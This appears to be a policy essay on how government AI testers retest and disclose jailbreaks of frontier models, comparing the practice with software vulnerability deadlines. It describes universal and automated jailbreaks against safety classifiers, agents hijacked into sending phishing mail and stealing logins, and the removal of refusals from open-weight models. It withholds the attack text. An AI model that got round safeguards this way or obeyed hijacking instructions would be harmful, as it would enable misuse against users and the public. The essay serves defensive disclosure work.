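Limiting access to a model reduces the number of possible attackers and makes the remaining ones easier to monitor. Anthropic was still restricting its Claude Mythos model to a small group when GPT-5.5 went on general sale. The Decoder mentions a suspicion that Anthropic did this more because it was short of computing power than for safety.

OpenAI restricted Astra differently, giving a small group of testers access for advanced hacking work and other customers a version with stricter safeguards. A retest is still needed because the restriction is itself a safeguard. Someone who jailbreaks the ordinary version could gain abilities that the company meant to reserve for the small group.

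OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and continued to test them. This approach is more defensible for a closed model, because the company can update its safeguards for everyone at once. OpenAI also has a 24-hour rapid-response programme. But a fix may come too late for the victims of earlier attacks.

OpenAI combined this approach with deliberately strict blocking. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and OpenAI plans to reduce the disruption to legitimate users over time. Strict blocking probably stops many clumsy attacks, but it helps less against a jailbreak designed to make harmful requests look harmless to the classifier.

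OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are good enough for launch. Both consider whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and they can answer yes even if nobody has verified a fix. The group reached a favourable finding on GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, although UK AISI hadn't been able to check the final version. The arguments for this approach include that a jailbreak is only one step in an attack and that the company can still ban the attacker. But the group relied on an internal report that outsiders can't read, so they can't judge how much the missing retest counted.

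A government tester that disagrees can't stop the launch, but it can take its objection to the company's leadership as well as to the engineers it usually deals with. It can ask the company to record its doubts in the system card, which may be why the GPT-5.6 card includes UK AISI's expectation of further jailbreaks. It can brief ministers and the national cyber-defence agency so that likely targets can prepare. After the launch, it can try the old jailbreaks on the public product from an ordinary account and report whatever still works. It can also publish its own view, at some risk to its future access.

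American officials can delay a release until the government has retested the fix. The US government kept its export controls on Fable 5 in place until after CAISI had tested the new classifier, though it isn't clear how much CAISI's results influenced the decision to lift them.

### How a retest can mislead

The most basic problem, as in the GPT-5.5 case, is testing a different configuration from the one customers get. This can happen even when nothing is broken, because OpenAI gives some customers looser safeguards. Vetted defenders can apply for these through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says Astra completes 92% of requests for demonstration exploits with that access, compared with 2.4% without it. The company lists stolen accounts of trusted users among the threats it plans for, so the looser configuration needs its own retest.

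The opposite mistake is also possible, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse more when an account looks risky. A red-teamer who has spent a week sending harmful requests from an ordinary account looks very risky, and may be testing a stricter product than a new attacker would face. Developers could reduce both problems by recording which safeguards were active in the retest and letting the testers repeat a few attacks on the public product on launch day.

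Testing only old attacks makes a new system look better than it is. On one set of prompts about severe biological misuse, Astra refused 98.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. Astra is probably much more robust, but OpenAI points out that attackers designed these prompts to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Replaying the jailbreaks UK AISI reported has the same bias, because the developer has had time to study them. The choice of harmful requests can cause a similar problem. OpenAI supplied the ones UK AISI used on GPT-5.5, and a developer might improve its defences on those requests without stopping the jailbreak. Testers can guard against this by withholding some requests from the developer.

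Stopping too early is probably the easiest mistake to make, since a retest often must fit into the last few days before a launch. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, yet the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A time limit that was generous for the first model could produce a clean result on the second simply because the testers ran out of time.

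A retest can also look better because the definition of a successful jailbreak has changed. GPT-5.6's private testers reported findings that OpenAI says it mitigated before launch. Astra's private testers found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. But for Astra, a jailbreak had to give users more than OpenAI's policies allow, and OpenAI then measured how much the jailbreak weakened the model. For GPT-5.6, the first test was whether a jailbreak produced forbidden output on several examples. The testers' access may also have changed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's private testers could read the monitor's reasoning, but for Astra's testers it mentions only feedback on which requests the safeguards blocked. Some of Astra's improvement is probably real, but it isn't possible to say how much.

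A safeguard can stop every replayed attack by blocking nearly everything, so a retest should include legitimate requests. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests. A fix that blocks too much is unlikely to last, because customers complain and the company loosens it.

A jailbreak that was blocked in an earlier retest can work again after a developer loosens a safeguard or releases a new model. Some of OpenAI's newer classifiers look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and the company has to train them separately for each model. In September it gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. UK AISI had expected to find more jailbreaks in that set. The new models are better at refusing by themselves. GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% of a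 set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not resist about one in five, and UK AISI's July results can't show whether its own jailbreaks are among them.

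## Deciding when to publish and what to withhold

Once a developer has fixed a weakness, or has failed to, testers must decide what to tell everyone else. People who find software flaws face the same choice, and many announce a deadline in advance so they don't have to negotiate each case.

### Deadlines in software security

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws from finders to vendors. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days "pretty tough" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also sees a drawback in keeping quiet, because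 finders who expect no official publication often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to make the vendor act.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to have a "90+30" rule. From 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero usually published on day 90.

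The team dropped this rule in November 2026. The page for Project Zero's *90+30 policy* now gives a single deadline of 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. The deadline drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) attributes the change to AI. Language models help attackers find flaws faster, so an attacker is more likely to discover the same flaw while the vendor is still fixing it. Attackers can also use a model to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days no longer keep the details secret. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves it little time to argue with vendors about whether each flaw is fixed.

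Three days later, Anthropic shortened the deadlines it gives others to fix software flaws. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. These deadlines don't cover jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models, but they would make it somewhat harder for the company to justify asking a government tester for six months to fix a serious one.

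The international standards focus on procedure. Under ISO/IEC 29147, vendors should give finders a way to report flaws and should publish advisories about them. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work between the report and the advisory, such as confirming the flaw and developing a fix. Neither standard sets a general deadline for publication.

For jailbreaks, a deadline that runs only from the date of the report is less open to dispute than the old Project Zero rule, which depended on the date of the fix. Everyone can agree on when a report was made, but developers can mean several things by "fixed".

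### Evidence that deadlines speed up fixes

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied whether vendors patch flaws faster once the flaws are public. Using combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

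For example, suppose a vendor is patching a flaw that is still secret and has a 2% chance each day of releasing the patch. It would have an even chance of releasing it within about 34 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 5%, that time would fall to about 14 days.

The study was observational, and flaws that become public early may differ from others in ways that the records don't capture. For example, angry customers may already be asking about some of them. The estimate also measures the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is meant to work by threatening publication. The threat probably works too, but the study supports this only indirectly.

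Project Zero (2019) offers more direct evidence in an FAQ last updated in July 2025. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had tried letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadline policy, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

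These figures come from the team that designed the policy and include no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports with no deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying work on other people's reports.

Some evidence points the other way. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The study found that releasing exploit code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies treat the problem as more urgent. But it covered only exploited flaws, so it left out any that a deadline helped fix in time. It also examined the release of working exploit code, and a finder can announce a flaw without releasing any. Together,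 the two studies suggest that finders should announce flaws on a deadline but be much more careful with working attacks.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of jailbreaks. OpenAI fixed the flaws behind CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so a deadline would have made no difference in that case. A deadline could matter more when a fix requires a new kind of classifier, because a company can easily postpone such a large project.

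### UK AISI's publication of an automated attack

In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the classifiers that protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026). According to the paper, UK AISI told both companies at least six weeks before publication. This appears to be the only case in which a government tester has said how much notice it gave. By the time of publication, both companies had reproduced the attack with UK AISI's help and were working on defences.

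Six weeks is close to CERT/CC's 45 days, but this was a single case and doesn't commit UK AISI to a timeline for future ones. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's blog post accompanying the paper, calls the publication part of a "responsible disclosure process" but gives no general deadline.

The team withheld the attack strings (the text that gets past the classifiers), the code and significant details of the method. It then checked whether this was enough by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. It concluded that anyone attacking a real product would still have to do substantial research and development. In the blog post, UK AISI adds that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help.

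This check is sensible because people who have spent months on a method are poor judges of what a newcomer could work out. It would be more convincing if the team had said how many engineers took part and how long they tried. The result may also go out of date. If attackers can use language models to turn a patch into a working exploit almost immediately, as Silvanovich argues, they may soon be able to fill the gaps in a research paper too. A team doing this check now should probably also give the draft to a capable AI agent with its refusals removed.

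Davies and colleagues give several reasons for publishing a weakness that the companies had not eliminated. The weakness comes from basic properties of classifiers, so no single patch will remove it, and an embargo until it was fixed might never have ended. They also think the central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar. Finally, they wanted defenders to know that they have to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as check each exchange.

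The claim about sophisticated attackers is the hardest to check, since outsiders can't see what those attackers are working on. It also has little bearing on moderately skilled people who might not have thought of the idea but could develop it with enough time. Withholding the details makes this harder for them but not impossible.

UK AISI described the attack when it published its advice about monitoring because companies would otherwise have had less reason to spend money on following the advice. The team also wanted to reach people who use classifiers for other purposes, and there are too many of them to brief privately.

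Publication therefore seems defensible, especially as the two companies most directly affected had time to respond. But UK AISI was judging its own decision, and a research body benefits from publishing impressive results. Its post, for example, ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs on the red team. Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed a claim in the post, so they evidently knew at least some of what UK AISI planned to publish. UK AISI doesn't say whether either company asked for changes or more time.

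### A worked calendar

Suppose government testers find a universal jailbreak in an unreleased model on 1 March and report it the same day. The developer fixes it on 8 March and launches the model on 22 March. The table shows when the testers could publish under different rules, and what would change if the developer never fixed the jailbreak.

| Rule | Fixed on 8 March | No fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero from January 2028: 30 days after the report | 31 March | 31 March |
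| Project Zero until November 2026: 30 days after a fix, or 90 days after the report if there is none | 7 April | 30 May |
| UK AISI's minimum notice in February 2026: six weeks | 12 April | 12 April |
| CERT/CC: 45 days after the report | 15 April | 15 April |
| Project Zero from February 2027: 60 days after the report | 30 April | 30 April |
| Project Zero at present: 90 days after the report | 30 May | 30 May |

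If the fix works, customers never use the vulnerable version, so it matters little to them whether the testers publish in early April or late May. The old Project Zero rule gave users 30 days to install a patch, but customers of a closed model have nothing to install. The testers could still use those 30 days to check whether variants of the jailbreak get past the fix.

The old rule is also ambiguous in this example. Project Zero counted the 30 days from when users could get the fix, but this model had no outside users until it launched on 22 March. Counting from the launch would move publication from 7 April to 21 April.

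If there is no fix, customers are exposed from the launch on 22 March. They would wait nine days for a warning under the 30-day rule, 24 days under CERT/CC's rule and 69 days under Project Zero's current rule. Project Zero's old rule would have given the developer more than seven extra weeks before publication because the developer had failed to fix the problem. Counting from the launch would also favour the developer unless the period were short. A six-week period would end on 3 May, and a one-week period on 29 March.

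However, a passed deadline isn't a good reason to publish a working jailbreak. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed software flaw helps attackers very little, because its reports usually cover only one part of an attack and the rest takes considerable skill. That argument doesn't apply well to jailbreaks, since a universal jailbreak may be a finished piece of text that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

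The testers could instead announce that the weakness exists and withhold the method. Willis (2025) describes a Project Zero trial that worked this way. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team published the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report, and the deadline. It withheld anything that would materially help someone find the flaw.

In the example, a week after the report is 8 March, when the developer may not have announced the model yet. The testers could wait until launch day and publish a short notice if the jailbreak still worked. OpenAI did something similar when it reported in GPT-5.5's system card that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak and had tried but failed to verify the fix.

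Such a notice might encourage some people to look for the weakness. But as Willis argues, nobody should be surprised that complex software has a flaw. The same is true of AI safeguards. More usefully, customers would learn that the developer knew about this particular weakness and launched the model anyway.

Evidence that criminals are already using a jailbreak should shorten the wait before disclosure. When a software flaw is under attack, CERT/CC says it would probably publish earlier, and Project Zero's traditional deadline is seven days. For a jailbreak, it makes sense to warn officials and likely victims sooner, but publishing its text would only give it to more criminals.

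### Choosing what to withhold

Details differ in how much they help attackers, so testers don't have to release them all at once. A staged approach might look like this:

| Detail | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| The developer, the model, the date of the report and the severity | At launch, or within about a week of the report if the model is already public |
| The date of the fix and the result of the retest | As soon as the retest is finished |
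| The general class of weakness and which safeguards failed | After a successful retest, or at the deadline in less detail |
| An outline of the method | After checking that skilled outsiders can't rebuild the attack from it |
| The attack text, the code and the model's harmful answers | Never in public, though other developers may need them |

The general class of weakness is the hardest to judge. If testers say that a classifier misses a certain kind of disguise, other developers can check their own classifiers, but attackers also know what to try. How much this helps an attacker depends on how broad the class is. Attackers learn almost nothing from the phrase "a universal jailbreak", but a phrase that describes what the attacker asks for may reveal the whole method.

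In software, the case for eventually publishing everything is strong. Project Zero says that publishing technical details helps defenders check whether a fix is complete and encourages improvements that prevent whole classes of flaws. Publishing jailbreaks has the same benefits, but it can remain dangerous after one company fixes its product, because the same text may still work on another company's model or on downloadable models that nobody can update. Testers can get most of the benefit by giving the full details to other developers and to researchers they trust.

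Finders disagree about whether to share details during an embargo. CERT/CC shares them with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products are not affected. Project Zero refuses by default, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. UK AISI says only that it gave advance notice to the companies whose systems it had tested. Other developers with similar classifiers may have learned about the attack only when it became public in February.

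The finder also has to decide what to publish when a developer disputes that the weakness matters. CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement alongside its own account, even if the two disagree. If a vendor won't fix a flaw reported by Project Zero, the team publishes the technical details immediately, reasoning that the vendor doesn't regard the flaw as a security problem. Project Zero says this policy has led vendors to assess its reports more carefully.

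Government testers could copy CERT/CC's practice without much risk. Following Project Zero's practice would be dangerous for a biological jailbreak, which could hurt people whether or not the company took it seriously. If the company refused to act, a tester could publish that refusal and the tester's own severity score but keep the jailbreak private.

### Developers without an agreement

CAISI also publishes safeguard results for Chinese models, and it doesn't appear to have disclosure agreements with their developers. On 30 September 2025, it released an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow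 a hijacker's instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

CAISI's later evaluations don't always cover safeguards. In December 2025, CAISI reported on the abilities and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but gave no jailbreak or hijacking rates. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) gave none either, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek improved on the 94%.

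UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations. They gave no jailbreak rate, but an attacker apparently wouldn't need a jailbreak for these tasks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed and more favourable. The model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. However, it never refused to help with 10 exploit-development tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

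CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding safeguards, while the American models had the protections the public gets. This is a fair test for someone who plans to download the model, but it doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own service is. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models itself and used public jailbreak prompts.

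It isn't clear whether CAISI told any of these developers before publishing. None of the three publications (the DeepSeek announcement, the GLM-5.2 report and the joint assessment of Kimi K3) mentions advance notice. The DeepSeek announcement reads more like a warning to customers than a report to a vendor. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

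An embargo would have protected very little in the DeepSeek case. The jailbreaks were already public, anyone could download the model and repeat the test, and the developer couldn't have fixed copies people already had. In *Security Stress Test*, a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, FAR.AI points out that developers can't patch open-weight models after release, so a shared bypass can keep working indefinitely. People who run such a model themselves can also remove its refusals entirely, as CAISI notes, and then they don't need a jailbreak.

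Telling the developer can still be worthwhile. The developer could add a classifier to its own hosted service, where many people use the model, and train the next version to resist the attack. Companies that build products on the model could add their own protections, but they need a public warning too, because the developer may not know who they are. These protections matter most for hijacking, because the victim is the person using the agent and wants it to be secure, whereas someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't install a fix.

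Telling a developer about a weakness helps most before it releases the weights, the files people need to run the model themselves. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. That was probably too little time to retrain the model, but Moonshot could have postponed the release. TechInformed reported that Moonshot went ahead with the release after the assessment.

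A six-week embargo that began on launch day would have lasted until 27 August, a month after the planned release of the weights. By then, Moonshot could no longer have withdrawn them, and companies whose networks might be at risk would have missed an early warning. The institutes had little reason to wait, since they described the weakness only in general terms. They could have told Moonshot as soon as they had the result and published a few days later.

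Testers need to be more careful about publishing new attacks on open-weight models than about publishing failure rates. CAISI used an automated system to develop hijacking attacks tailored to each model it compared with GLM-5.2, and its report includes the success rates but not the attacks. For a closed model, testers might share such attacks more widely once the developer has blocked them, but copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable as long as people use them, so testers may have to keep those attacks private for years.

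## What the public learns afterwards

Someone who wants to know what government testers found in a particular model has to consult several kinds of document. The developer usually writes the most detailed one. The institutes often leave out the model's name in their own reports on safeguards.

### Where findings appear

Most findings about named American models are published in system cards. The developer writes the card, so it decides which outside results to include and how to phrase them. UK AISI evidently has some influence, since OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that the institute expected further jailbreaks, but neither side has explained who approves the wording. The cards usually omit the dates of individual findings. Developers publish the cards at launch, so there is no obvious place to report a weakness that testers discover a month later.

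A developer can describe later discoveries in a blog post, and in September 2025 both NIST and UK AISI left the details to such posts. The developer decides when to write one and has an obvious reason to prefer weaknesses it has already fixed.

UK AISI controls the wording of its own reports, within any limits it has agreed with developers. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, it said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests.

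UK AISI has named some of the models it tested. In 2024 it evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found several ways to jailbreak it, according to the business magazine Raconteur. But judging by the institute's list of blog posts, few of its later reports on named models cover how well their safeguards work, and most cover what the models can do or how they behave.

Ministers give the least detail. After Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes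 the exchange in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Another question asked whether the institute had assessed xAI's chatbot Grok before launch. Narayan answered in February that the institute regularly tests models from leading companies and helps improve their safeguards when it finds vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). He didn't say whether those models included Grok. In March he gave the same "running commentary" answer when asked what information the department held on the institute's assessment of Grok.

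Journalists sometimes see more than Parliament does, subject to conditions. A New York Times reporter watched the British red team get dangerous biological instructions out of a chatbot, and the newspaper agreed not to name the product. According to the newspaper's article, which The Star republished, the institute shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

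Some findings are never published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to bypass safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST held back the results, reportedly for political reasons, and had still not published them when the story broke the following year. The exercise belonged to a different NIST programme from CAISI's company agreements, but it shows that a government body, too, can have its own reasons not to publish a finding.

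### The pooled results

UK AISI has published results without model names since its early days. In May 2024 it reported on five models that it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that the institute said the models came from "major labs" but did not say which ones, or whether it had tested the latest versions.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, does this on a larger scale, drawing on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. UK AISI writes that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so an attacker would lose little accuracy by using one of these jailbreaks.

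The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, a 40-fold difference in effort.

The testers broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but they had to invent a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes therefore mostly show that the first developer hadn't blocked a known attack. If it had, the testers might have needed hours for that system too, and the ratio between the two times would have been much smaller.

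The institute also doesn't say whether one company made both systems. Elsewhere in the same report, it describes two recent models from different companies that took very different amounts of time to break. Some or all of the 40-fold difference could therefore be due to which company made each system rather than to progress over six months.

The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the rise less carefully, as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" "between model generations". Computer Weekly then wrote of an increase "across multiple model generations". Within days, a comparison of two unnamed systems had been reported as a trend, and readers couldn't easily correct it because they didn't know which systems the institute had compared.

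According to the rest of the safeguards chapter, some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Protection also varied by subject. In a talk that month, Davies gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

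UK AISI's list of posts showed no second edition of the report as of 26 October 2026, but the first edition's general finding has held up. In May 2026 The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

### Who can use an unnamed result

A company buying an AI product can conclude that no vendor's safeguards are unbreakable and that it needs its own protections. Raconteur gives regulated businesses roughly this advice, saying they should test AI systems as they would any other high-risk infrastructure.

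But the buyer can't use the results to choose between vendors, because it can't tell whether it is about to buy the 10-minute system or the seven-hour one. Raconteur also cites 1.8 million attempts to break 22 anonymised models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. That average could include one very weak product among several strong ones. A bank also probably cares more about hijacked agents than about biological weapons, so even the seven-hour figure may be of little use in judging the protection it needs. It would do better to ask each vendor whether government testers examined the version on sale, what they found and whether they retested it.

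A researcher learns that every tested system had universal jailbreaks, but can't repeat the timed attacks or check whether the testers had the same access to both systems. The red team may also have improved during the six months, in which case the ratio understates how much better the second system's safeguards were.

The uneven results are useful to a legislator because the institute attributes them mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences, which supports the case for a minimum standard. But the results don't show which companies would fall below that standard or whether those companies have since fixed the problem. A legislator can't tell which companies are in the sample either, because ministers won't say which models the institute tests.

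### A checklist for a disclosure

A useful account of a weakness would give outsiders eight facts, none of which requires an explanation of how the attack works:

- the model and version
- the class of weakness
- the date the testers found it
- the date they reported it
- the date the developer fixed it
- the result of the retest
- the remaining risk
- who wrote the account

Testers are responsible for the delay between finding a weakness and reporting it, and the developer for the delay between the report and the fix. The list leaves out the launch date because that is nearly always public.

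The table applies the checklist to the main public cases from 2025 and 2026. A dash means the public account gives no specifics. The table omits Chinese models because the institutes haven't mentioned reporting any weakness to the developers of those models.

| Model and version | Class of weakness | Found | Reported | Fixed | Retest result | Remaining risk | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
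| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Software flaws combined with hijacking | – | "Immediately" | Within one business day of the report | – | – | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent, early versions, 2025 | Seven universal attacks | – | – | Yes, no dates | Further rounds, but no result for each attack | New attacks said to be harder to find | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Jailbreak past every biological safeguard | – | – | Still in progress at launch | – | Attacker would probably lose the account | OpenAI |
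| Anthropic's classifiers, several versions, 2025 | Five examples, including universal jailbreaks | – | – | Mostly, no dates | Newer versions tested, but no result for each weakness | Work continuing on one jailbreak | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, February 2026 | Automated universal jailbreaks | – | At least six weeks before publication | Not by publication | – | No single patch will remove the weakness | UK AISI |
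| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Universal jailbreak for hacking | – | – | Several updates, no dates | UK AISI couldn't verify the final version | – | OpenAI and UK AISI |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Narrow jailbreak for hacking, found by Amazon | – | By 12 June | By 30 June | New classifier blocks over 99% | Other narrow jailbreaks likely | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking | – | – | By launch, no dates | – | UK AISI expects similar jailbreaks | OpenAI |

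None of the eight accounts gives the date of discovery or the exact day of a fix. Five also omit when the testers reported the weakness, and the other three indicate it only roughly. Outsiders can therefore estimate how long each weakness stayed open only within wide limits.

Retest results are nearly as scarce. Only Anthropic's account of Fable 5 gives a figure for how well the fix worked, and that case had become a public dispute with the US government. In six of the eight cases, the developer alone wrote the detailed account.

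Public accounts cover the class of weakness and the remaining risk better than they cover dates. This is a little surprising, because those first two details are the most likely to help an attacker. Companies may leave out dates because a date can make them look slow, or because nobody asks.

### Freedom of information

The public can also ask for records that the institutes haven't published. Nobody seems to have requested a safeguard finding, at least not with a public outcome, so it is uncertain how the exemptions would apply.

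Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a government department for information it holds, and the department normally has 20 working days to answer. The Act covers UK AISI because the institute is part of a department. Its website describes it as a directorate of DSIT, but since the move in July 2026 a request would presumably go to the Cabinet Office. The Act also covers emails and documents that AI companies send to the institute, though not the companies themselves.

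Several exemptions could apply to a vulnerability report:

- **Security bodies (section 23).** A department can withhold anything that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies. The NCSC is part of one of them, GCHQ, so this could cover findings that UK AISI worked on with the NCSC. There is no public interest test.
- **National security (section 24).** This could cover a working attack even if no intelligence agency was involved.
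- **Confidential information (section 41).** This protects what a company gave the institute in confidence, such as classifier scores. It fits less well with what the institute's own testers discovered, because the information has to come from someone else.
- **Commercial interests (section 43).** A company could argue that news of a weakness would cost it customers.
- **Research (section 22A).** The institute could withhold results from a continuing research programme that it plans to publish, if early release would harm the work.

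Under sections 24, 43 and 22A, officials have to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for secrecy. An attack method would almost certainly stay secret. Officials would find it much harder to refuse a request for the number of weaknesses the institute reported in 2025 and how many days developers took to fix them, especially if it didn't ask for company names. The department could still refuse if finding the answer would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work under the rules. If the institute keeps a log of its reports, finding the answer should take less time than that.

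Two requests to DSIT on other AI subjects give some idea of how it responds. One was for the prompts that four ministers had typed into ChatGPT and similar systems. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the information but refused under section 14, which covers vexatious requests, because of the burden of answering. The other concerned the government's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to the reply, the department had run no trials under the agreement in that time. A narrow question about an agreement with a developer can therefore get an answer, even when the answer is embarrassing. Neither request tested the exemptions for security or confidentiality.

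The US Freedom of Information Act covers CAISI because NIST is a federal agency. Exemption 1 protects properly classified records, so records of tests in classified environments are probably exempt. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information obtained from a company. American courts have generally held that it doesn't cover information the government produced itself, unless that information repeats or reveals what the company supplied. The exemption would therefore cover CAISI's notes on how the company's classifier works, but might not cover its record of its own successful attack. Exemption 5 could protect drafts and internal advice.

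The form of CAISI's agreement with a developer could also affect what the public learns. If they work under a cooperative research and development agreement, CAISI can withhold some commercially sensitive results for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them. NIST hasn't published the agreements, so it might make sense for a requester to ask for those first.

### How much to publish

The reason for withholding a system's name is strongest while the weakness is still open. If the institute had named the system that it broke in 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, attackers would have known where to try that trick. A result that doesn't name the system helps them much less. This reason weakens once the developer has blocked the attack, and the institute could then name the model without describing the method.

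FAR.AI already names models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it showed both customers and attackers which products were weak. FAR.AI isn't a government body, so it doesn't face quite the same pressures, though it relies on developers for some of its work.

The other main reason for silence is to keep access to models, and the institute's position looks weaker than it did in the summer. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, though it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the decision raised fears in Britain that only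 Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Neither outlet links the decision to anything the institute had published, but officials deciding whether to name a model will presumably bear it in mind.

The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency, public understanding and trust among the government's reasons for publishing the pooled results. Results that don't name the weak products can only partly serve those aims, which is one argument for fuller reporting.

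Naming companies in the results would also give them a reason to improve. If safeguards depend mostly on effort, as UK AISI believes, a company's reputation with customers should reflect how much it spends on them. When results are anonymous, customers can't tell which companies made the effort, and a careless company can even benefit from a headline about a 40-fold improvement it did nothing to achieve.

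Companies might respond to public disclosure of weaknesses by giving testers less access, or by training their safeguards to do well on UK AISI's tests. Publishing the dates of reports and fixes carries little of that risk. The institute could publish the typical time from report to fix across all developers, without naming any of them, so that readers could see whether fixes are getting faster.

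## Should government finders follow software disclosure norms?

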